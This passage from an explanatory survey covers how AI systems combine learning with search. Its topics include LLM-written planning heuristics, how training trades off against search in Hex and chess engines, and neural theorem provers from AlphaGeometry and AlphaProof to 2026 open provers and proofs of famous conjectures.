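| Best earlier learned heuristic | C++ | 371 | 226 |
| Written by DeepSeek R1 | Python | 373 | 237 |

R1's heuristics solved the most problems overall, and all 200 programs cost about $6. Their lead over the best hand-made heuristic came entirely from two domains, both of which have efficient solving strategies. In the other six, the hand-made heuristic solved slightly more, but it ran in a much faster planner. Within the same Python planner, R1's heuristics beat FF overall and in those six domains.

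Each of R1's programs worked in only one domain, unlike a hand-made heuristic such as FF, which works in any. Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, removed this limitation by using an evolutionary loop like AlphaEvolve's to write general heuristics in C++. They kept the best programs at different levels of accuracy and speed. Their best heuristic solved more problems than the strongest hand-made one on domains not used during evolution. Starting evolution from a trivial heuristic worked better than starting from FF, even though it sometimes produced a variant of FF.

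Results in other kinds of planning were favourable but more mixed. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) studied planners that break large tasks into smaller ones. A configuration fixed in advance solved 143 of 180 problems, compared with 132 and 130 for two existing heuristics in the same planner. Even the best combination of models and algorithms, chosen separately for each problem, only matched the leading planner, PANDA. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) reported results in planning with numerical quantities that matched those of the best planners in many cases.

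These heuristics may overestimate, so they cannot guarantee the shortest plan. In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026), the language model instead writes code that chooses simplified versions of a problem. The planner solves these exactly and stores their costs in tables, which never overestimate the cost of the full problem. A* therefore still guarantees a lowest-cost plan, and the language model's code affects how fast the search runs.

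### Exact scores and small gains

Most of these systems could test a proposed solution quickly and exactly. A program can check whether a cube is solved, whether a tensor has been reduced to zero, or how large an encoder's output is. Chemistry had no such test, because checking a reaction takes a laboratory experiment or a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. Segler and colleagues therefore could not generate millions of training examples and relied on published reactions instead. Chip design has a reliable measure of quality, but only after the rest of the layout is complete, so placement programs usually optimise a substitute that is faster to compute.

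The gains depended heavily on what people had already achieved. The hand-coded chemistry search solved only 4% of its test molecules in a minute, leaving much room for improvement. Engineers had already refined video codecs by hand for decades, and MuZero controlled only one of the many decisions involved in encoding, so its gain was small. AlphaTensor's 47 multiplications were likewise only 4% fewer than Strassen's 49. A small advantage on every move can be enough to win nearly every match in a board game, but engineering results are measured only by the amount saved.

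A saving of a few per cent can compound when a procedure applies it repeatedly. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices by repeatedly splitting them into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks takes six levels of splitting, because 4^6 = 4,096. In arithmetic modulo 2, AlphaTensor's method needs 4% fewer multiplications than Strassen's at each level, and about 22% fewer in total.

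## How training, search and hardware trade off in board games, 2020 to 2026

A developer can make a game program stronger by training it longer, letting it search more before each move, or improving its design. Board games require little enough computing power that researchers can vary these separately. Experiments with Hex measure how much extra training makes up for less search, and experiments with chess show how well a trained network can play without search.

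### The exchange rate in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 copies of different strengths during training and had them play about 700 million games. The whole project took roughly 600 GPU-hours.

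Jones compared the strongest programs produced with different amounts of training compute. Between random play and perfect play, the best rating rose by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in training compute. Jones also gave a simpler rule, that a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three.

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) pointed out that the two figures do not quite agree. At 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, doubling the compute adds 150 points, enough to win 70% of games. Winning two in three games corresponds to 120 points per doubling, or 400 per tenfold increase.

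Each step up in board size multiplied the training compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9 × 9 board needed about 49 times as much as a 7 × 7 board. Curves fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones.

In these tests, every program searched 64 nodes, or positions in the search tree, per move. Jones then varied the search on the 9 × 9 board from 1 node to 512. With ten times as much training, a program could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search. For example, a program that needed 480 nodes per move would need about 32. Another tenfold increase in training would reduce that to about two nodes. Further training could then replace almost no more search, because a program has to evaluate at least one position.

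These node counts hold only if each node takes the same amount of compute before and after the extra training. If the developer uses the extra training compute for a larger network, each node takes more compute, so the same cut in search compute leaves enough for fewer nodes.

### When extra training pays for itself

Developers pay for training once and for search at every move, so the cheaper choice depends on how many moves the program will play. Suppose that training the 480-node program takes as much computation as a billion node evaluations. The 32-node program then takes ten billion to train, but saves 448 evaluations on every move. It recovers the extra nine billion after about 20 million moves:

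| Moves played | Total with 480 nodes a move (billions of evaluations) | Total with 32 nodes a move (billions of evaluations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.5 | 10.0 |
| 20 million | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| 100 million | 49.0 | 13.2 |

For a single match, more search is much cheaper. For a program that serves millions of players, more training is.

An intermediate plan can take less total compute than either extreme. For a program that will play 20 million moves, three billion evaluations of training would allow a search of about 130 nodes per move, for a total of 5.6 billion evaluations. If Jones's exchange rate holds throughout the range, the total compute needed to reach a given strength is lowest when training uses about 1.2 times as much as all the moves the program will ever play. A limit on thinking time or training compute may rule that plan out.

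Jones measured the rate at which training can replace search in only one simple game, on small boards and with searches of at most 512 nodes. Extra search also helped less near the smallest and largest search sizes, so the rate is most accurate for those in between.

### Scaling in other games

Neumann and Gros repeated the training experiment with Connect Four and Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They trained each network six times from different random starting weights, to check that the results were not due to chance. They expressed the results as a power law,

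strength ∝ C^α,

where C is training compute and a player's Elo rating is 400 × log₁₀(strength). The rating therefore rises by 400 × α points for each tenfold increase in compute. They measured the effect of network size in the same way, after training every network long enough that compute did not hold it back:

| Game | Elo gain from ten times the training compute | Elo gain from a network ten times as large |
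|---|---|---|
| Hex (Jones) | About 500 | Not measured separately |
| Connect Four | About 220 | About 350 |
| Pentago | About 220 | About 350 |

Extra compute improved play by similar amounts in Connect Four and Pentago, but by more than twice as much in Hex. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference. It may come from the games themselves, or from the network designs, since Jones made networks deeper as well as wider, while Neumann and Gros changed only the width. The evidence is therefore stronger for a regular pattern within each game than for any particular rate of improvement.

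They also found that the best network size for a given amount of training compute grew about fourfold with each tenfold increase in compute. It was best to stop training long before the network had finished improving. Extending this trend to the compute DeepMind used suggests that the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero networks were much too small, but this is a very long extrapolation, from networks at most 256 neurons wide to convolutional networks trained with vastly more compute.

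In a later study, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that ratings in checkers and Oware, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds, rose with network size and then fell. The programs had not reached perfect play, since Oware programs trained with other settings achieved higher ratings.

The likely cause is how often different positions appear in training. In Connect Four, individual positions become much rarer across games as play goes on. Checkers and Oware games tend to converge on a small set of endings, so some late positions occur very often even though they matter little. The larger networks predicted results better in these late positions but worse in the more important early ones. This explanation fits the measurements, but Neumann and Gros showed only a correlation in two games.

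### Stockfish and Leela

Stockfish, one of the two best-known chess programs, evaluates each position quickly and searches an enormous number of them. The other, Leela Chess Zero, follows AlphaZero's design and uses far more computation on each position, but searches far fewer.

Until 2020 Stockfish scored positions with handwritten rules. Version 12, released that September, added a small neural network called NNUE, a type that programmers had developed for shogi. The network's inputs record which pieces stand on which squares. A move changes only a few of these inputs, so the program updates its previous calculation instead of repeating it, which an ordinary processor can do very quickly. Version 12 won ten times as many pairs of games against version 11 as it lost. In 2023 the developers removed the handwritten evaluation, but the network had learned from an earlier Stockfish's evaluations,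 so it still indirectly contained some of the handwritten chess knowledge.

Leela's developers have replaced its convolutional network with a transformer called Chessformer, which Monroe and colleagues describe. A transformer calculates how much each part of its input should influence every other part, and in Chessformer the parts are the 64 squares. Chessformer can link a bishop directly to the far end of its diagonal, whereas a convolutional network needs several layers to connect distant squares. It also adjusts these links to the position, since a diagonal matters only if a piece can move along it.

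Monroe and colleagues tested Leela's engine with two networks, a Chessformer of 191 million weights and an older convolutional network of 195 million. The engine played more than 100 Elo points stronger with Chessformer at each of three time limits. By comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 points in the 14 months between versions 16 and 17. Chessformer was slightly smaller than the older network and needed only about 60% as much computation per evaluation, so the gain came from a better design rather than a larger network.

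Using Chessformer networks, Leela beat Stockfish in the final of a Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) knockout cup in January 2023 and won two other TCEC tournaments in 2024. But Stockfish has won all twelve main TCEC seasons since mid-2020. It beat Leela 57.5–42.5 in the 2025 final. In the season that ended in April 2026, Leela came third and Stockfish beat another engine, Reckless, 59–41. Stockfish beat Leela more narrowly in the November 2026 cup final, 12.5–11.5.

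A small network with a huge search is therefore still the strongest design in tournament chess, by a modest margin. We cannot use these results to calculate an exchange rate between training and search, like the one for Hex, because Stockfish runs on ordinary processors and Leela on graphics chips, and the two programs differ in almost every other respect.

### Chess without search

A network could in principle learn to choose the moves that a search would find, and then play without searching. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how closely a network could approach this. They had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in the positions from 10 million online chess games. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and took the equivalent of 24 years on a single processor.

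"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" (2024) describes transformers of up to 270 million weights, trained to predict Stockfish's estimates of each move's chance of winning. To play, the program uses the network to rate every legal move and picks the best, without examining replies. Memorization cannot explain its strength, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data.

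The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap:

- People usually resign lost positions, while programs play on. The network gives the same top score to many winning moves, so it may wander between plans and let a win slip.
- People and programs on Lichess rarely play each other, so their two rating scales may not match.
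- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs punish more reliably than people do.

To limit the first problem, the researchers had the program evaluate the network's five best moves with Stockfish whenever the network rated all five as almost certain to win. If Stockfish also rated them that way, the program played the one Stockfish rated highest. The online ratings therefore include a little help from search in won positions.

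*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids calling such networks "grandmaster-level", a term many accounts use, because online ratings are much higher than over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks in long tournament games.

Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament among programs with and without search. AlphaZero and Leela each played in three ways: taking the policy's favourite move, trying every legal move and choosing the position the value network rated best, and running a search of 400 simulations:

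| Program | Policy only | Value only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela, with an older network | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Network trained on Stockfish's estimates | – | 2,299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, as used for training | – | – | 2,711 |

Search added 440 points to Leela's value network and 566 to its policy. The network trained on Stockfish remained about 400 points below it. Making the network larger brought diminishing returns. Going from 9 million to 136 million weights added 234 points, and then doubling its size added 40. Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether an even larger network would close the gap with Stockfish.

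Better design has helped more. On the same scale, Monroe and colleagues rated Chessformer at 2,374 when it played the move its policy ranked highest, and at 2,466 when it evaluated each legal move once and chose by value. The second rating is about what AlphaZero's older network achieved with a search of 400 simulations.

Playing without search can still take a lot of computation. Monroe and colleagues estimate that the network of Ruoss and colleagues needs 427 billion arithmetic operations per decision because it has to rate each move separately. Chessformer evaluates a position in 7.6 billion operations, so Leela could search about 56 nodes with the computation needed for one such decision.

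All of these networks also learned from search. Stockfish's search produced the training data for Ruoss and colleagues, and Chessformer learned from games in which Leela searched 600 nodes before each move. This resembles AlphaZero's training cycle, except that the teacher stays fixed. The experiments show that training can give a network much of the benefit of search, but not that a chess network could become this strong without search at any stage. Programs for Stratego and Generals.io did reach the top level without it.

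### Predicting future positions

Another approach, DiffuSearch, trains the network to predict its next move together with the positions and moves that Stockfish predicts will follow (Ye, Wu and colleagues, *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, 2025). The network starts with blank placeholders and fills them in over 20 steps, revising the predictions with the lowest confidence, so that later moves can influence the first one.

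Trained on 10,000 games, DiffuSearch was rated 1,728. An ordinary network that predicted only the next move was rated 1,075, and a program that used ordinary networks to guide 100 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search was rated 1,186. With ten times as many games, their ratings rose to 1,995, 1,467 and 1,469, respectively.

DiffuSearch's lead of more than 500 rating points over tree search is weak evidence of how it would compare with a good search. In the larger test, 100 simulations added only two points to the ordinary policy, probably because the value network was too weak to guide them, whereas 400 simulations added hundreds of points to Leela. DiffuSearch was also about 700 points below Stockfish, which had supplied its training data, and its 20 rounds of revision add computation to each move.

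When Ye and colleagues trained DiffuSearch to predict only future moves, it chose Stockfish's move 15% of the time, compared with 22% for the ordinary network. When they trained it to predict future positions as well, it chose Stockfish's move 41% of the time.

### Look-ahead inside a network

A network that plays well without search might recognise patterns, or it might work out future moves internally. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence of the second in one of Leela's transformer networks. They studied puzzles in which the player makes a move, the opponent replies and the player's next move completes the idea. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe their three tests:

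1. They changed a puzzle slightly, for example by adding a piece, so that the solution no longer worked. They then copied the network's internal numbers for one square from the changed puzzle into its calculation for the original. Copying the square where the player's second move would land reduced the probability of the correct first move unusually strongly.
2. They blocked the connection through which information passed from that square to the square where the first move lands. Blocking this one connection also had an unusually large effect.
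3. They trained a simple program to read the player's second move from the network's internal numbers. In a repeat of this test by Sandmann and colleagues, such a program was right up to 90% of the time on puzzles the network solved.

The first two tests matter most because they show that the network uses the information it contains. The evidence covers short tactical sequences and does not show that the network compares many branches as a tree search does.

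### Solutions that later layers override

Sandmann and colleagues studied the same network, which processes a position in 15 layers, and devised a way to read off the move it would choose if the calculation stopped after any given layer. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an earlier layer but not in the final output.

Of the 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles collected, 87% involved a sacrifice. In 68%, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move, one without a capture or check. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues identified was still active in these positions, and in 97% of them the network's value estimate was higher for the correct move than for the one it chose.

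Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a general preference for safe moves. To test this, they calculated which change to the network's internal numbers would reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on its moves, and applied it near the end of the calculation. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On 10,000 separate, ordinary puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 newly solved and 129 newly failed.

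In these positions, the search that normally produces Leela's training targets gave the correct move 93% of its simulations on average, so the training method was not at fault. The network had probably learned to prefer cautious moves because they work in most positions, and it also preferred them here, where they don't. In play, a long enough search recovers the forgotten solutions, but the late layers delay this by lowering the correct move's prior. The late layers help the search on puzzles that the network already solves.

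Changing the preference for safety restored the solutions, which is strong evidence that this preference causes many of the errors. A weaker preference would not necessarily make the network play better, because puzzles are chosen for their surprising winning moves, which ordinary positions seldom contain.

### Training beyond imitation

Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve a Chessformer network for play without search. They argued that copying a search teaches such a network the wrong things, because the search's choices only roughly match what works best without search, and because the training games contain positions that a stronger, searching player reaches. They therefore let the network play against itself without search for about 2,000 training steps and rewarded it for winning.

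Like AlphaStar's developers, Miłosz and colleagues used a penalty to keep reinforcement learning from abandoning useful moves too early:

Σ p(a) × log(p(a)/q(a)),

where p(a) is the starting network's probability for move a and q(a) is the new one. If the starting network gave a move 0.20 and training lowers it to 0.02, that move adds 0.46 to the penalty. Lowering it to 0.002 adds 0.92. The Diplomacy programs used the same measure with the two policies exchanged, which discourages moves that people would not play. This version discourages abandoning any move that the starting network found promising.

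They compared the results with those of a network trained only on puzzle solutions:

| Network | Puzzles solved, of 100,000 | Change in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 93.9% | – |
| Self-play without the penalty | 94.0% | −0.5 |
| Self-play with the penalty | 94.7% | +16.6 |
| Trained on puzzle solutions | 96.8% | −258 |

The gain of 16.6 points has a margin of error of about 8 and came from the best of many versions, so luck probably accounts for part of it. With a different rule for choosing moves during self-play, the penalty added only about two points. The best version with that rule solved 94.9% of the puzzles.

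The loss of 258 points is much larger and shows that solving puzzles and playing well are different skills. A network trained only on puzzles may learn to look for a brilliant move in every position. This is another reason not to interpret the steering experiment's success as a gain in playing strength.

Self-play without search improved only slightly on what the network had learned by imitating a search. For most of the newly solved puzzles, the starting network had already ranked the right move second or third. The experiment was short, so longer training might achieve more.

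### How much progress came from hardware

Faster computers improved both training and search, so it is difficult to separate the contributions of hardware and software. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected ratings and computing power for chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The computing power these programs used grew by a factor of about 100 million over that period. Each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, compared with the roughly 200 that Deep Blue's designers had expected.

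Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in the chess ratings, which leaves 12% for everything else, including better software. In Go, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 246 points. Across chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, computing power accounted for 49% to 94% of the variation in performance.

The 88% figure probably overstates what hardware alone contributed. Newer programs had both faster machines and better software, so a statistical comparison counts some of the gains from software as gains from computing power. Thompson and colleagues also measured a chess program's computing power by the number of positions it examined, which rises when programmers write more efficient code.

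Both better software and faster hardware have made computer chess stronger. One experiment found that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue reached that level with vastly more computing power. Old programs also play much better on modern machines.

Both findings can be true because hardware and software reinforce each other. In an invented example, four combinations have these ratings:

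| Program | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| New | 2,500 | 3,200 |

Replacing the computer first adds 400 points and the new program then adds 800, so hardware appears responsible for a third of the progress. Replacing the program first adds 500 points and the new computer then adds 700, so hardware appears responsible for more than half. Because the result depends on the order of replacement, no single percentage describes the contribution of the computer or the program. The same difficulty affected the tests that removed parts of AlphaGo.

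The chess data end just before Stockfish adopted its neural network. Several later improvements, including Chessformer's 100-point gain, clearly came from software, because developers measured them on fixed hardware. At the historical rate of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, gaining 100 points would have taken about 2.6 times as much computing power. The real figure is probably higher, because extra search now brings smaller returns. At the rate Braun measured for the largest searches, 100 points would take more than five times as much search.

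Software progress has also depended on hardware. Since 2013, Stockfish's developers have tested proposed changes by playing tens of thousands of games between the old and new versions on volunteers' computers. By November 2026, these tests had used more than 20,900 years of processor time to play over 10 billion games. The latest Stockfish is stronger than earlier versions even on an old computer, but its developers needed this computation to find out which changes worked.

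## Searching for mathematical proofs, 2020 to 2026

Theorem proving shares two of the features that made board games suitable for self-play, exact rules and a clear result. A computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean, so a program can attempt millions of proofs and learn from those that succeed. In 2024 a system trained this way, together with a separate geometry program, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Several systems reached gold standard in 2025. In November 2026 a mathematician working with a language model proved the Riemann hypothesis and released the proof in Lean.

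### Proof as a one-player game

In Lean, the position is a list of goals, each with the assumptions that the prover may use. A move is a tactic, a short command that changes the goals, for example by splitting a problem into cases or applying a known theorem. The player wins when no goals remain. This proof tree derives "(P and Q) or (P and R)" from the assumption "P and (Q or R)":

```
Goal: (P and Q) or (P and R)      Assumption: P and (Q or R)
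 |
 |  tactic: split the assumption into its two parts
 |
Goal: (P and Q) or (P and R)      Assumptions: P; Q or R
 |
 |  tactic: treat the cases Q and R separately
 |
 +-- Goal, assuming P and Q:  prove the left side   -> no goals left
 |
 +-- Goal, assuming P and R:  prove the right side  -> no goals left
```

A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks the finished proof against basic logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* likens it to a referee. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. But the kernel checks a proof only against the statement written in Lean, so if someone translates the problem wrongly, a valid proof may establish something easier than the original.

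A tactic in Lean is a piece of text that can contain any formula, so the number of possible moves is unlimited and a program can't list them all as it can in chess. It has to generate a few tactics from its policy and search among those.

In proof search, subgoals play a role similar to an opponent's. To prove a goal, the program needs only one tactic that works, but it must then prove every goal that tactic leaves behind. *Aristotle* (The Harmonic Team, 2025) points out that this makes proof search a minimax problem. The program chooses the most promising tactic, and an imaginary opponent replies with the hardest remaining goal.

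### AlphaGeometry's constructions

Many geometry proofs need a point or line that the problem does not mention. Suppose triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and we want to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. Adding D, the midpoint of BC, creates two triangles, ABD and ACD, whose sides match. The triangles are therefore congruent and the angles are equal. These steps are mechanical once D is in place, but a program could add infinitely many other points, most of them useless.

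DeepMind's AlphaGeometry divides the work between a symbolic engine and a language model. The engine applies rules of geometry and algebra until it reaches the conclusion or can find no new facts. If it gets stuck, the language model proposes a construction, such as a midpoint, and the engine tries again. The program explores up to 512 sets of constructions in parallel.

In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained the language model without any human proofs. They generated nearly a billion random sets of premises, used the engine to deduce what followed, and traced each conclusion back to the premises it needed. Each problem therefore came with a known solution, as DeepCubeA's scrambled cubes did. The process produced 100 million different theorems. About 9% needed a construction, meaning that the proof used points that did not appear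 in the conclusion, and the model learned to propose such points.

The test was 30 olympiad problems:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Engine with geometric rules only | 7 |
| Engine with geometry and algebra | 14 |
| The same, with constructions proposed by GPT-4 | 15 |
| The same, with constructions from handwritten rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

With the trained model's constructions, the engine solved 11 problems that it could not solve alone. With handwritten rules in place of the model, it solved only four more than it did alone, although Trinh and colleagues gave it a similar amount of computation. A wide search mattered less, since AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems when it explored 8 sets of constructions at a time instead of 512.

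### AlphaProof's search

AlphaGeometry works only in plane geometry, whereas DeepMind's AlphaProof uses Lean, which can express most of mathematics. Language models had been proposing steps for proof searches since OpenAI's GPT-f in 2020. In 2022, HyperTree Proof Search added a tree with separate subgoals and solved 41% of miniF2F, a test set of high-school competition problems. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof performed much better by adapting AlphaZero's method.

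AlphaProof's network is a transformer with 3 billion weights. It reads the current goal and assumptions as text, then produces a set of suggested tactics and an estimated value, V. The value is minus the number of steps that the longest remaining branch of the proof will need. The search selects tactics by a version of AlphaGo's rule, the average result plus an exploration bonus, with the average result replaced by

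Q = γ^(−V−1),

where γ is a number below 1. Q is 1 for a goal that one more step will finish, and it falls towards 0 as the remaining proof gets longer.

Suppose tactic A leaves two goals that need 2 and 9 steps, while tactic B leaves two that need 6 and 7. AlphaProof counts only the longest branch, so A has a value of −9 and B a value of −7. If γ is 0.9, Q is about 0.43 for A and 0.53 for B. The search favors B, although A's proof has fewer steps in total. This steers the program toward splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

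When AlphaProof chooses which of several subgoals to work on, it uses 1 − Q instead of Q. After tactic A, the easy goal scores 0.10 and the hard one 0.57, so the search starts with the hard one. If that goal turns out to be unprovable, the program has not wasted effort on the easy one.

At each new goal, AlphaProof samples tactics from the network, runs them in Lean, discards those that fail and merges those that have the same effect. Unlike a Go program, which can eventually try a move to which its policy assigns a low probability, AlphaProof can try only the tactics it has generated, so it samples more at goals that the search visits often. Because it has no opponent waiting for a move, it never has to commit to a step and keeps a single tree until it finds a proof or runs out of simulations.

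### Training on 80 million problems

AlphaProof, like AlphaGo, first learned from human examples. Its network trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library. It then trained by reinforcement learning, which required a supply of problems. Every game of Go starts from an empty board, but each theorem is a different starting position, and people had written relatively few problems in Lean.

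DeepMind therefore trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate problems into Lean. The model turned about one million problems into 80 million formal statements, with many versions of each problem. On 50 representative olympiad problems, its translations were correct 60% of the time. Mistakes did little harm in training, because the program could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem.

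For each attempt, the training system randomly chose whether AlphaProof would try to prove or disprove a statement. It selected problems more often if AlphaProof had solved them on some attempts but not others, and it allowed more simulations after failures. The network learned to predict the tactics in successful proofs and disproofs and the number of steps left at each point. It did not learn from failed attempts, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned from every game, won or lost.

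This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's chips running for 20 days. Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days. Training also made the search more efficient. The final network solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, a level that earlier versions could not reach even with far more search. Extra search could not substitute for training here, although Jones had found that it could over a wide range in Hex.

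### Training on variants of one problem

For its hardest problems, AlphaProof continues training after it receives the problem. A language model writes variants of the problem, including simpler cases, generalisations and statements that might serve as steps in a proof. The program uses the promising variants to generate more, for up to 15 rounds, which yields hundreds of thousands. AlphaProof then repeats its reinforcement learning on the original problem and these variants. Proving the easier variants teaches the network which tactics suit this kind of problem, and it may eventually be able to prove the original. AlphaProof uses test-time compute to change the network's weights as well as to search.

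Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on miniF2F, on 258 past IMO problems without geometry, and on 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates:

| Method | Average computation per problem | miniF2F | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
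| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Search with 360 times as much computation solved another 10.5% of the IMO problems. Training on variants, with a further thousandfold increase in computation, added 14.6 percentage points. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore added about four points in the first step and five in the second. The comparison does not include plain search with 500 TPU-days, so it is unclear how much of the second gain came from the variants and how much from the additional computation.

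The results also varied by subject. With the largest compute budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the IMO problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

### The 2024 olympiad

Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July 2024 that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four of that year's six IMO problems. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Translating one combinatorics problem took them more than a day.

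Some problems, such as "find all functions with this property", require an answer as well as a proof. For these, the Gemini language model generated 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6. It then trained on variants of the statements that remained.

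AlphaProof solved problems 1, 2 and 6, which covered algebra and number theory. Problem 6 was the hardest of the contest, and only five human contestants solved it. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days of training on variants of the problem, while human contestants have nine hours for all six problems. Hubert and colleagues do not say how many chips the contest run used. The result shows that the method could solve such problems, but gives only a rough idea of how much computation they required.

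### Gold-level results in 2025

Four companies' systems reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems. According to the Harmonic Team, they worked in different ways:

| System | Developer | Method | Solutions checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | Harmonic | Tree search over steps in Lean | Lean, with a separate geometry solver |
| Seed-Prover | ByteDance | Writes a whole Lean proof, then revises it after errors | Lean, with a separate geometry system |
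| Gemini Deep Think, advanced version | Google DeepMind | Reasons in ordinary language, with extra training in mathematics | Human judges |
| General-purpose reasoning model | OpenAI | Reasons in ordinary language | Human judges |

Aristotle adds informal planning to a search like AlphaProof's. A language model drafts a proof in ordinary language, breaks it into lemmas (smaller results that build on one another) and translates their statements into Lean. The tree search tries to prove the lemmas, then the main theorem. If it fails, the language model keeps the proved lemmas, revises the others and starts another round. Like AlphaProof, Aristotle can also retrain its network during the attempt, in this case on the traces of its own searches.

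The formal search can repair mistakes in the informal plan. One draft did not distinguish a sequence that falls at some point from one that keeps falling. Aristotle kept the draft's main ideas and filled this gap while proving the lemmas in Lean.

*Aristotle* reports that the search used a model with more than 200 billion weights, many parallel runs of the lemma procedure and several rounds of revision. People translated the problem statements into Lean. The system solved five of the six problems and failed on the last, as did the other gold-level systems.

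These results suggest that olympiad mathematics does not need an explicit tree search. Seed-Prover wrote whole proofs, and the systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not use Lean. But their solutions needed human judges, and checking a long proof in ordinary language can be almost as hard as finding one.

### Open provers in 2026

AlphaProof's code and training data remain private. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) rebuilds a small version of the method and releases everything needed to train it. Kripner and Straka trained a network from scratch on 10 billion tokens of mathematics and code, then on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib. In the last stage of training, the network spent 45 hours trying to prove about 97,000 automatically translated statements, using eight GPUs for the network and other processors for Lean.

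NanoProof solved 50.8% of miniF2F with 16 attempts per problem. AlphaProof solved 96.3% of the same test set with two TPU-minutes of search, but NanoProof used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's total computation. NanoProof also beat HyperTree Proof Search with about one-ninetieth of the computation. It is not yet strong enough for IMO or Putnam problems.

Kripner and Straka also describe how such searches repeat work. In one run, 18% of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal already on the same path. At 32% of the goals, the network proposed the same tactic more than once. Forcing it to vary the first token of its tactics raised the success rate by two percentage points when the search had only 16 simulations. The software that connected the prover to Lean also accepted some invalid proofs, so Kripner and Straka checked every final proof again as a separate file.

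Other provers with downloadable weights are much stronger. Goedel-Prover-V2, which writes whole proofs, solved 88.1% of miniF2F with 32 attempts. BFS-Prover-V2, which searches step by step without splitting subgoals, solved 86.1%, or 95.1% with a Gemini model as planner. Both build on large language models, whose earlier training used far more computation than the whole of NanoProof. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether a small model with a tree search can compete with a large language model given the same amount of computation.

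### The Riemann hypothesis

Olympiad problems have known solutions that use a limited set of techniques, but in 2026 AI systems began to solve famous open problems. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* dates this change to May, when an OpenAI model settled a question Paul Erdős had posed about distances between points. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released 706 results at once.

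On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's language model. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. Their positions determine how far the distribution of prime numbers can stray from its average pattern. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not for all L-functions, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains.

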